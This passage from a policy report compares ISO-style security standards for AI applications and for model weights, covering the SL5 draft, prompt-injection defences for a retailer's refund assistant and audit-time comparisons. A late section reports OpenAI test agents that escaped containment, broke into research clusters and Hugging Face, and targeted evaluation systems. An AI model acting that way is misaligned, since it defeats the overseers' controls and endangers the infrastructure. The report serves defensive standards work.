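| Requirement: determine the company's role | The retailer records that it is a customer and the software firm is the application provider | AI Controls Matrix |
| Requirement: consider a list of AI attacks in the risk assessment | The retailer cannot overlook prompt injection | ISO/IEC 27090 |
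| Requirement: assess harm to others | The retailer counts leaked customer data as well as lost refunds | 2019 privacy extension |
| Requirement: test before launch and after changes | The retailer keeps the results and fixes the problems found | prEN 18282 |
| Control: separate instructions from data | The software firm marks emails as data | AIS-15 in the matrix |
| Control: isolate tools | A hijacked assistant cannot reach the payroll system | AIS-13 in the matrix |
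| Control: check outputs before acting on them | A separate program rejects refunds above the cap | AIS-10 in the matrix |

The extension could leave out passwords, backups and locked doors, which ISO/IEC 27002 already covers. It could also leave out defences against the theft of weight files, because most companies that use AI applications hold no valuable weights. It should probably keep the defences against copying a model through its public interface, since the company that runs the interface has to apply them. *prEN 18282* similarly covers attacks that extract a model's parameters through its outputs or interfaces, but leaves the security of the underlying infrastructure to other standards.

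ISO's ban on performance levels would prevent the extension from setting a pass mark for the tests. The European draft can include acceptance criteria as well as testing requirements because it isn't a management-system standard. CEN-CENELEC wrote it to support the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, though it can be used for other systems too. For data poisoning and several other attacks, it has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the attack. It covers threats to generative AI in only about a page, without those divisions, so it may not help the retailer much with prompt injection.

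The UK government intended its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) to help create a standard with baseline security requirements at ETSI, another European standards body.

### What a certificate could say about prompt injection

No complete fix for prompt injection is known. A language model receives the retailer's instructions and the fraudster's email as one sequence of text. Training and markers make the model more likely to treat the email as data, but they don't guarantee it. CEN-CENELEC state more generally in their draft that AI-specific security risks "cannot be fully eliminated".

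If the retailer's defences stop 99 percent of attempts and the fraudster sends 500 emails, about five will succeed, costing the retailer 4,500 euros. If the payment system rejects any refund above 50 euros unless a person approves it, the same five emails will cost at most 250 euros. The 99 percent rate may also not hold, because a fraudster who finds an email that works can send it again. The cap applies even when the model is completely fooled, and an auditor can check it by attempting a larger refund.

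ISO/IEC 27001 is reasonably well suited to this kind of flaw because it lets the risk owner accept any risk the controls can't remove. With an extension like the one in the table, a certificate could truthfully state that the retailer assesses the risk of prompt injection, tests the assistant, and has a process for limiting the damage from a successful attack, but not that the assistant is secure against prompt injection.

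Even the more modest statement could go out of date quickly. The developer may replace the model several times before the certificate expires. Each new model could respond differently to the same email, so the retailer's old test results might no longer apply, and the next surveillance audit could be months away. Requiring a test after every change would help, but only if the retailer knows when the model changes. The retailer's contract with the software firm should require notice before a new model goes live, and the firm needs the same commitment from the developer.

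## Model weight protection: the SL5 standard

The SL5 Standard for AI Security is the most detailed text on protecting model weights from intelligence services. This 2026 draft is named after the highest of RAND's five security levels, and it adds to NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of controls, rather than to ISO/IEC 27001. An ISO committee could reuse much of the content, but it would first have to address some basic differences between protecting weights from a state and running an information security management system (ISMS).

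### Five levels, each with its own attacker

RAND (2024) introduced the security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They sorted attackers into five categories by their resources, then collected estimates of how well each category could carry out each known way of stealing weights. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the number of ways at 38. Each level describes the defences that should probably stop one category of attacker:

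| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state institution on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
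| SL5 | One of the most capable state institutions on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The same intelligence service could appear in both of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the weights.

RAND describes the categories as thresholds on a continuum, and the estimates are rounded averages of opinions that sometimes differed a lot. A level is therefore an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but unlike an ISO 27001 certificate, it specifies an attacker.

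Frontier developers seem to be well short of the top levels. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the reviews without access to its internal systems. Both companies say they are certified to ISO 27001, which doesn't require defences that would stop a state attacker.

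### A draft that starts with the slowest work

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of the SL5 standard in March. The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. About 100 specialists from frontier developers, government and data centre companies worked on the technical side. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), although being listed doesn't imply endorsement. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart now runs a lab that is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

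The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. The first version therefore concentrates on facilities, hardware and the workforce. A developer can change its password rules in a week, but it needs years to construct a shielded building, influence the design of a chip or vet a team of custodians. A developer that waits until an intelligence service is a pressing threat will start too late. An ISO project that began in early 2027 and used its full 36 months would finish in 2030, after the task force's target date.

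The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is still at version 0.1 in the web edition updated on 4 June. Its 43 controls fall into ten families. Eleven controls concern networks and communications, and nine concern the supply chain. About ten do little more than refer readers to NIST's guide on supply chain risk. Later versions will add ordinary security by building on the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

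The SL5 standard is mainly intended for developers close to automating their own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, by then, a model's research inside the company will be worth more than the answers sold to customers. The network they describe supports training and internal use and has no outside connection. The standard therefore covers the research cluster, which OpenAI's published ISO 27001 scope doesn't mention. But a developer couldn't serve customers from such a network, so any copies of the weights behind a public service would need different rules.

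RAND's report dealt only with the theft of weights, but the SL5 draft also covers sabotage, research secrets, and a model's inputs and outputs. It includes outputs because a rival can train an imitation of the model on them, which is one form of the model stealing that ISO/IEC 27090 addresses.

### What an overlay does

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of about a thousand controls and enhancements. US government agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. A lot of its controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. An overlay fills some of these blanks and adds guidance for a particular use, but leaves the original control in place.

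One control, for example, calls for vestibules with two sets of interlocking doors at locations the organisation defines. The SL5 overlay defines these locations as every entrance and exit of a "Red Zone", the hardened area where staff may store or process protected information. The guidance adds sensors to detect anyone who follows a colleague through the doors.

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for building on SP 800-53 with an overlay. SP 800-53 is well tested and the usual choice for organisations that need high security. Organisations that already use it can adopt the overlay easily. And an overlay lists only the new requirements.

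The third reason supports an ISO extension equally well. The second depends on the developer, since an ISO extension would suit developers that already have ISO 27001 audits. The first reason is stronger, because many of the draft's rules for buildings, cables and radio shielding come from US government documents written for organisations that already use NIST's controls.

### Three controls in detail

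A developer keeps its model weights in a "Weight Enclave", a part of the network reserved for systems that need direct access to them, such as training systems. Under control SC-7(10), hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is one megabit per second. The connection could carry about 20,000 words of text a second, but an intruder who used all of it would need 185 days to copy the weights. If the intruder compressed them to a quarter of their size, copying would still take more than six weeks. The cap slows the theft even if every alarm fails, and gives the developer time to notice.

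This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. A research team can keep its outputs small by summarising its results, or by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer is sent out. A popular chatbot can't keep them small enough, because a million customers each receiving ten words a second would need about 60 megabytes a second. At that rate, an intruder could copy the same 2 terabytes in less than ten hours.

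The enclave also restricts research. It has to be in a single facility, it can't connect directly to other enclaves, and anything too large for the cap has to be moved on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. The SL5 standard suggests carrying updates between sites once a day, but describes this idea as speculative and invites better ones.

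Control AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations, mainly those involving the weights or the keys that protect them. At least one must be a custodian with the highest of five staff clearance levels. The developer might split a cryptographic key between the two so that neither can act alone. An intelligence service that had recruited one engineer would have to recruit a second or trick someone into approving the request.

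The SL5 standard relies on this control partly because private companies may not be able to vet their staff well enough. Under a related control, PS-3, employees fill in a form modelled on the one for US government security clearances. The developer also interviews candidates for the two highest levels, as well as people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest. But it can consult only sources legally open to private companies, so the standard suggests that governments may have to help.

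SA-4, the third control, requires developers' purchase contracts for AI chips to specify memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted links between chips, protection against tampering and a check that all code has an approved signature. Chip makers have to include these features before they send a design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the host's processor for some of this protection, and that commercial chip makers didn't plan for physical attacks. A developer may therefore be unable to comply for some years, however much it spends.

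SA-4 also requires shielded racks for machines that process the weights, because electronic equipment gives off signals that a spy could pick up and decode. The racks must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. A tester could check whether a rack meets this figure, but a lower requirement is still under consideration.

ISO/IEC 27002 already has a general control close to each of these:

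| SL5 control | Nearest control in ISO/IEC 27002 | What an ISO extension would add |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | 8.12, data leakage prevention | A hardware cap on data leaving the enclave |
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | 5.3, segregation of duties | Two approvals for operations on weights |
| PS-3, personnel screening | 6.1, screening | Deeper checks for custodians, repeated at fixed intervals |
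| SA-4, acquisition | 5.20, security in supplier agreements | Security features for AI chips, and shielded racks |

The SL5 standard's content could fit into an ISO extension without much trouble, either as new controls or as guidance under existing ones, but the controls would still be optional.

Five of the 43 controls concern hostile content, such as poisoned training data or text designed to manipulate a model. Developers must keep all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening. According to the draft, no available screening method works well enough against sophisticated attackers. Even a standard for weight protection therefore has to include some of the defences the retailer needs for its refund assistant.

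### NIST's own overlays

NIST is also writing overlays for AI, but by late October 2026 it had released only a concept paper and one annotated outline. The project's page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The title referred to "Securing AI Systems" until 20 October, when NIST changed it after an executive order required government agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

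NIST has chosen to build several overlays on one shared catalogue instead of writing a single AI security standard. It plans to cover five uses: assistants built on language models, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The retailer would probably use the overlay for assistants or the one for single agents. Weight protection seems most likely to fall under the overlay for developers, since NIST lists model weights among the components the project will address.

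NIST's overlays will probably be much less demanding than the SL5 draft. In its January outline for predictive systems, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already has the "moderate" set of SP 800-53 controls in place, the middle of three, whereas the SL5 draft will build on rules for classified information. NIST also says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they like. Two overlays on the same catalogue can therefore provide very different levels of protection.

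In July 2026 NIST released another draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and security gaps in AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

### What existing standards miss in a training cluster

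*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models with widely used security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SP 800-53, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices. It concludes that these standards work for the environments they were written for but were not designed for AI training.

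Much of the difficulty of protecting model weights comes from how data moves in a training cluster. An ordinary data centre inspects traffic as it enters and leaves, but most of a training cluster's traffic flows between chips, at speeds that can make inspection infeasible. An intruder who gets into the cluster may therefore meet few further checks. The small computers that start, update and monitor the servers are another weak point, because someone who controls them could take over much of the cluster.

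Existing standards also give too little attention to checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training in case of a failure. A checkpoint contains the weights at that moment, so a thief who steals the latest one may get nearly the finished model. Stopping the cluster to investigate a suspected theft is expensive, so a manager may be tempted to let training continue.

The foundation recommends starting from the most demanding of NIST's three standard control sets and adding an overlay for AI training. It calls for treating checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems, isolating the management network, and writing plans for incidents such as weight theft.

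These gaps are in ISO/IEC 27001's list of controls and its advice, not in its management process. An extension would make developers less likely to overlook checkpoint theft and spare them from inventing the controls on their own, so the analysis is a fairly good argument for one. But it covers only data centres that train models and have a single owner and tenant. It leaves out the machines that serve finished models to customers, which also hold the weights.

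The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, likewise found no security standard specific to AI data centres. It recommends writing one in phases, beginning with current best practice.

### Four ways to govern developers' security

A good list of controls achieves little if developers have no reason to follow it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American schemes for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. This RAND report then compares four approaches for AI:

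| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since none of the approaches exists yet in the form they describe. Under the first approach, Congress would pass a law covering every developer of high-risk models. Its requirements would include protection against state attackers, and a new institute would inspect sites, commission government attacks on the developers' defences and suspend operations if necessary.

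ISO 27001 certification most resembles the industry-led approach. Mitch and colleagues expect the organisers of such a scheme to keep requirements lenient so that companies will join. But the companies' engineers would help write the requirements, which should make them more practical. An ISO extension could also be part of the first approach if a law required developers to get certified against it.

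### A fixed attacker and a chosen risk

The SL5 draft bases its requirements on an assumed attacker, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 would let a developer accept the risk of theft by a foreign intelligence service and still keep its certificate.

Developers already make decisions of this kind. In an August 2026 risk report, according to Faisal, Anthropic described some attackers as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, namely sophisticated insiders and states that exploit previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer could stop them and that it was investing heavily to be able to. Anthropic at least disclosed this decision, which ISO/IEC 27001 would have let it keep private.

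The best reply is that a regulator can decide which attacker developers must defend against. It could publish a set of weight controls that must stop an SL4 or SL5 attacker and make certification compulsory, much as Germany's energy regulator made its own catalogue compulsory and fixed the scope. A developer could then no longer decide on its own to accept the risk.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. That view supports both a rule of this kind and sharing the cost, since a company can't reasonably pay for defence against a foreign state as it does for defence against burglars. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

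According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, an Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 will require large frontier developers to protect their model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from January 2027. This general duty makes safeguards compulsory but doesn't specify which attackers they have to stop.

A regulator that adopted the SL5 draft would also have to close a gap in it. The draft applies to "covered models", and each developer sets the capability thresholds that decide which models those are. A developer could set its thresholds so high that none of its models were covered. The draft specifies the attacker to defend against but, like ISO/IEC 27001, lets the developer choose the scope.

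### Required strength

ISO bans performance levels in management-system standards, but most SL5 controls don't set one, so the ban wouldn't exclude them. For example, a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights describes a measure, and an extension could include it as a control or even as a requirement.

The ban is a problem for controls that depend on a number, such as the 100 decibels for shielded racks or a maximum rate for outgoing data. These would have to go in a companion document. ISO already publishes documents that grade the security of products. In April it released a new edition of ISO/IEC 15408-5, which contains ready-made packages of requirements for evaluating IT products (ISO, 2026). The higher packages call for testing against more capable attackers, rather like RAND's levels.

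The SL5 draft takes a similar approach to the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and doesn't let the developer decide how good the encryption should be. It requires two devices in series from different suppliers, each with a cryptographic module validated to at least level 3 of FIPS 140-3, an American standard that adopts ISO/IEC texts.

But a laboratory can't test a data centre on a bench as it would an encryption device, because the security of the weights depends on guards, custodians, contractors and the connections between all the parts as well as on the equipment. A developer that bought only certified equipment could still lose the weights because a technician left a cable in the wrong socket. A companion document would therefore need requirements for the whole site, which ISO has less experience of writing.

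### Secret measures in a public text

A published standard also gives attackers a list of defences to prepare for. ISO circulates its drafts to national standards bodies, including those of countries whose intelligence services the standard would be meant to stop. RAND accepts that developers have security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders.

A standard can publish the rule and leave the details to the developer. Anyone can learn from the online SL5 draft that outgoing data should pass through a hardware cap, but not how high a developer has set its cap, who its custodians are or where it has put its sensors. ISO/IEC 27001 works in much the same way, since a company's risk assessment and treatment plan don't have to be public. The attackers SL5 is meant to stop would probably guess most of the general measures anyway.

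This reply is weaker for measures that only governments can supply. Thiergart and colleagues say NSA-certified encryption devices may be preferable to commercial ones, but only the US government and its contractors can get them, so an international standard couldn't require a French or Japanese developer to use them. It could require equipment approved by the developer's own government, but the strength of the protection would then vary by country.

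Auditors would need to see the secret details, so a certification body might have to use people with government clearance. With only a few frontier developers to audit, it may be more practical for a government to provide the auditors.

### Audits and attacks

ISO 27001 auditors work from samples, and a skilled attacker looks for whatever they didn't sample. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Finding a way in isn't an ISO 27001 auditor's job, so the break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI's auditors were careless.

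An extension could require developers to commission attacks on their own defences. Auditors would check that the tests had taken place, that the testers were independent and that the developer had fixed the problems they found. SP 800-53 already does something similar in SC-7(10), which calls for regular attempts to get data out. The SL5 draft lets the developer decide how often to run these tests, but a minimum frequency would be better.

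No private testing firm can replicate an attack by 1,000 specialists working for years with state support. The government testing that Mitch and colleagues propose would come closer, since an intelligence agency can use methods that aren't publicly known. Even so, hostile testing is much better at exposing weak defences than at proving that defences are strong, because a team that fails to reach the weights in two months has shown only that it couldn't reach them in that time.

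The SL5 draft also has a weakness in verification that ISO's system could help correct. Its rules for buildings come from those for US intelligence facilities, which a government official has to accredit. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager accredits them instead. Thiergart and colleagues ask in an appendix whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides little, because a security chief whose company has just paid for a new data centre will be under pressure to approve it. An accredited certification body would at least send outsiders to inspect the doors, examine the approval logs and interview the custodians.

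## Two extensions or one merged standard: a worked comparison

The SL5 draft, ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Controls Matrix contain most of the material an AI security standard would need. ISO could use it to cover weight protection and application security in one merged standard, two extensions of ISO/IEC 27001, or two standalone standards. ISO has already tried extensions and standalone standards on other subjects.

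### The precedents side by side

| Text | Built on | Own certificate? | Who sets the scope | Who sets the strength | Controls added | Years since previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27017 (cloud) | ISO/IEC 27002 | No | Organisation | Organisation | 4 (7 in 2015) | 10.7 |
| ISO/IEC 27701:2019 (privacy) | ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 | Only with ISO 27001 | Organisation | Organisation | 49 | First edition |
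| ISO/IEC 27701:2025 (privacy) | Harmonized structure | Yes | Organisation | Organisation | 49, plus 29 copied | 6.2 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) | Harmonized structure | Yes | Organisation | Organisation | 38 | First edition |
| ISO/IEC 27019 with Germany's IT security catalogue | ISO/IEC 27002 | Yes, on the basis of ISO 27001 | Regulator | Operator, starting from a high damage rating | A set of energy controls | About 7 |
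| TISAX (car suppliers) | Questionnaire drawn from ISO 27001 and 27002 | Yes, as labels | ENX, for each listed site | Car makers, through "must" requirements | Parts on prototypes and data protection | Version 6 in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (attacks on AI) | General security standards | No | Organisation | Organisation | Advice by attack, no control list | First edition |
| AI Controls Matrix | The Cloud Security Alliance's cloud catalogue | Yes, STAR for AI | Organisation | Organisation | 247 in all | About 1 |
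| SL5 draft (model weights) | NIST SP 800-53 | No | Developer | The draft, by type of attacker | 43 | Draft only |

Under all of ISO's own texts, each organisation decides how strong its protection should be. Only the German energy scheme, TISAX and the SL5 draft have outsiders set part of that level. None of ISO's three designs would change this by itself, so the comparison below covers cost, clarity and upkeep.

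### An invented developer and an invented retailer

The following example is an illustration. The companies and control lists are invented, and some of the audit times are assumptions.

A developer has 1,000 employees. Of these, 95 work with the weights of its frontier model, and another 55 build and run an agent it sells to other companies. The developer has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the whole company because its customers ask for one.

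The retailer with the refund assistant now rents this agent directly from the developer. The retailer has no ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It has 50 employees, 12 of whom run the agent or decide on refunds the agent isn't allowed to approve.

Suppose weight protection needs 40 new controls and application security needs 30. Two extensions would add these to the 93 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. A standalone standard would also have to copy general security controls, as the 2025 privacy standard did. An application security standard might need to copy only 30 of them. A weight protection standard or a merged standard might need the same 30 plus another 30 on subjects such as guards, networks and staff vetting.

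Each company would then have to compare its own controls with lists of these lengths:

| Design | Developer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| One merged standard | 223 (93 + 130) | 130 |
| Two extensions | 163 (93 + 40 + 30) | 123 (93 + 30) |
| Two standalone standards | 253 (93 + 100 + 60) | 60 |

The developer faces the same 163 distinct controls in every design, and any beyond those are duplicates. With two standalone standards, the developer would see 30 of the controls three times and another 30 twice, possibly worded slightly differently.

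The retailer's list is shortest with a standalone standard for application security, but it would omit some ordinary threats that the retailer might then overlook, just as the new privacy standard has no control on malware. Under the merged standard, 40 of the 130 controls concern weights the retailer never holds. The retailer could exclude all 40 for that reason, so they would be only a minor inconvenience. A committee could avoid even that by putting the weight controls in a separate table, as ISO/IEC 27701 does for controllers and processors.

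### Audit time

IAF's *Application of ISO/IEC 17021 for Audits of Integrated Management Systems* (2023) sets the rules for auditing several management systems together. The certification body works out the audit time for each standard separately and adds them up. It can then adjust the total, but may not reduce it by more than 20 percent. Auditors must still cover every applicable requirement of each standard. They save time by holding one opening meeting, writing one report and checking shared elements such as document control once. The reduction is only for this overlap, as European Accreditation explains, and is separate from any reduction for the company's characteristics or number of sites.

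Most of the numbers come from published tables. IT Governance's *Typical ISO 27001 certification costs* lists 18.5 days for a first ISO/IEC 27001 audit of a company with 1,000 people. Its table follows ISO/IEC 27006, whose latest edition is ISO/IEC 27006-1, so current figures may differ slightly.

Nobody has published audit times for an AI security standard, so this example uses the ISO/IEC 42001 times from Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*. These depend on a company's role and headcount. An audit takes 12 days for an AI producer with 95 people and 10 days for one with 55. It takes 17.5 days for a company with several roles and 150 people, which seems the best match for a developer under a merged standard. The retailer only uses AI and has 12 people, so its audit takes 4 days.

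With two standalone standards, the developer starts from 18.5 + 12 + 10 = 40.5 days. The discount depends partly on how many of the standards each auditor is qualified for. Suppose the team has three auditors, one qualified for all three standards, one for two and one for a single standard. IAF uses the same team as its example. The formula counts each auditor's standards beyond the first and divides by the highest possible total:

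100 × [(3 − 1) + (2 − 1) + (1 − 1)] / [3 × (3 − 1)] = 50 percent

If the developer has also integrated its systems reasonably well, a score of 50 percent allows a 10 percent reduction, to about 36.5 days. If each auditor knew only one standard, the score would be zero and there would be no reduction. That could easily happen, because few people are likely to be experts in both prompt injection and shielded server racks.

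With a merged standard, the developer starts from 18.5 + 17.5 = 36 days, and the same discount brings this to 32.4.

Suppose each extension takes half as long to audit as a standalone standard on the same subject, because the ISO/IEC 27001 audit would already have covered the management clauses. The developer then needs 18.5 + 6 + 5 = 29.5 days, with no further discount because the halving already allows for the overlap. IAF says its rules may not apply to sector-specific standards built on ISO 9001, the quality standard, so a committee writing AI extensions should specify how to calculate their audit time.

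| Design | Developer, before discount | Developer, 10 percent discount | Developer, 20 percent discount | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One merged standard | 36 days | 32.4 | 28.8 | 4 |
| Two extensions | 29.5 days | – | – | 12 (10 + 2) |
| Two standalone standards | 40.5 days | 36.5 | 32.4 | 4 |

For the developer, two standalone standards take the longest to audit. At the 10 percent discount, the extensions would be faster than the standalone standards as long as auditing an extension took less than about 82 percent of the time needed to audit a standalone standard. To be faster than the merged standard, they would have to stay below about 63 percent.

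None of this matters much to a company that can train a frontier model. IT Governance estimates that a day of auditing costs between 400 and 1,250 euros, so the seven-day difference in audit time between the extensions and the standalone standards would cost the developer less than 9,000 euros.

The choice matters more for the retailer, which needs 4 days for a standalone or merged standard but 12 for the extension, because the extension requires an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate first. The 8 extra days could cost it up to 10,000 euros, and it would also have to build an ISMS. Limiting the ISMS to the 12 people who work with the agent would reduce the total to 8 days.

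If the retailer certified the whole company instead, it might still be able to count fewer people. European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* allows a certification body to count a group of employees who do identical work as fewer people, down to the square root of the group's size. If 25 of the retailer's employees pack parcels, they could count as 5. The retailer would then have 30 people for audit purposes, and its ISO/IEC 27001 audit would take 8.5 days instead of 10.

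These differences recur every year. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the first audit. That would be 10 to 12 days for the developer in all three designs. For the retailer, it would be 4 days with the extension and just over 1 day without it.

The developer's real total would probably be higher. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, starts an ISO/IEC 42001 calculation from the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts for complex systems, high-risk uses and reliance on other companies. The tables are also for management system audits, so inspecting a guarded data centre or hiring people to attack it would take additional time.

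### What a buyer learns from the certificate

Before renting the agent, the retailer wants to know whether the developer protects the agent against malicious emails. With a merged standard, the developer would show the retailer a single AI security certificate. The retailer would have to read the scope and the Statement of Applicability to find out whether the auditors had looked at the agent, the weights or both. The retailer would hold a certificate for the same standard, even though its main security measure was a cap on refunds. A committee could reduce the confusion by requiring each certificate to state the holder's role, or by issuing separate labels as TISAX does.

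With two extensions, the retailer could ask for the application security certificate, and a government could ask for the one on weights. If the developer had only the first, anyone could see that it had not shown its weight protection to an auditor. This would work only if the extensions contained requirements. If they just listed controls, as the cloud extension does, the developer's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could mention them only with a note that nobody had assessed conformity to them.

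Two standalone standards would separate the subjects equally well, but a certificate to either would not imply that the holder has an ISMS. Customers would learn that the retailer manages the risks of its agent, but not whether it protects the rest of its online shop.

### When ISO/IEC 27002 changes

Suppose SC 27 revises ISO/IEC 27002 in 2032 and again merges and renumbers the controls. If the extensions cited the old edition by date, the developer and the retailer would have to match the old controls to the new ones themselves until SC 27 updated the extensions. That update took almost four and a half years for cloud services. If the references were undated, the new edition would apply immediately, but a reference to a particular control might point to the wrong one.

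The merged standard would remain usable after the revision because it contains its own copies of the controls. The retailer could ignore the revision. The developer would have up to 60 controls in two versions, one in its ISO/IEC 27001 audit and one in its AI security audit. With two standalone standards, the developer could have three versions of the same logging control.

Committees could bring two extensions or two standalone standards up to date at different speeds, so a dispute over guarded buildings wouldn't delay new advice on prompt injection. A merged standard needs only one revision, but disagreement about either subject could delay all of it.

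The rules for auditors would also need updating. ISO did not align its rules for ISO/IEC 27001 auditors with the 2022 controls until March 2024. TÜV NORD CERT told clients that it had to apply the new rules to every audit starting after 31 March 2026, four years after the controls changed.

Standalone standards would need their own rules for auditors. ISO (2025) published the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors in July 2025, 19 months after the standard itself. A merged standard would need one such document, and two standalone standards would probably need two. Extensions could build on the existing rules for ISO/IEC 27001 auditors.

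### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls and broke into parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that the activity inside OpenAI targeted the automated systems that evaluate its models.

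OpenAI's summary doesn't mention any theft of weights, but in response OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved and tightened access to model weights more generally. Agents had escaped containment and reached the kind of computers that a weight extension would protect.

Neither extension would necessarily have covered the test. The agents weren't a product in use, so an application security extension might have left them out. A weight extension limited to the machines that store weights might have left out the test environment. A merged standard that simply combined these two scopes would have had the same gap.

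A better scope rule would close the gap in all three designs. A rule that followed the German energy scheme and covered every place from which someone could reach the weights might have included the test environment.

Certification might still not have prevented the incident. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, which auditors working from samples of records would be unlikely to find. Auditors could more realistically have checked who was responsible for acting on warnings. One team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July didn't understand its significance.

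In its technical report, OpenAI says agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is now specifying which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a test. Information didn't reach the right people even though everyone involved worked for the same company. Putting both subjects in one standard would not have solved this without a rule about who must inform whom.

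The rules on combined audits would help a little. If auditors find a failure under one standard, IAF requires the certification body to consider what it means for compliance with the others. If the body suspends one certificate, it has to investigate the effect on the rest. A finding that agents could escape their test environment should therefore lead the body to ask whether the weights are still secure. But these rules apply only when one certification body audits several standards together. If the developer used different certifiers for its agent and its weights, the standards themselves would have to require the developer to inform both of such a finding.

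### The case for merging

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a single ISO standard on both subjects, but there is a reasonable argument for one. A frontier developer runs agents on the same networks that hold its weights, so two standards would each cover only part of a connected system. The agent team and the weight team might each assume that the other had secured the connection. Under a merged standard, one risk assessment would cover an attack that starts with a malicious document, compromises the agent and then reaches the weights.

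Pötsch sees a similar gap between an ISMS and an AI management system. He wants the four AI modules proposed for Germany's security catalogue grouped together, partly because AI security requirements depend on one another. This grouping is close to a merged extension because it has no separate set of modules for weight protection. The AI Controls Matrix also covers both subjects in one catalogue.

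However, two extensions would share an ISMS, so the developer could record the whole attack as a single risk, give it one owner and choose controls from both lists. To ensure this, each extension could require the developer to name someone responsible for every connection between its agents and its weights. The gap is therefore a better argument against two standalone standards, which could have separate scopes and risk assessments, than against two extensions.

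Even with extensions, the developer might limit its application security certificate to the agent it sells and its weight certificate to the training cluster. The internal agents that write its code could then fall outside both. A committee would need a common scope rule to prevent this, which would be easier to keep consistent in one document than in two.

### The case for separating

The two companies have different duties. With separate texts, a law could require a few developers to be certified for weight protection without involving thousands of retailers.

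The Foundation for American Innovation recommends overlays on proven standards as "the primary means for standardization" and warns that the security problems multiply as more architectures, owners and uses are considered. NIST is likewise writing separate overlays for different uses of AI. Both preferred a shared base with additions over a single text for everything, though neither was choosing between these three ISO designs.

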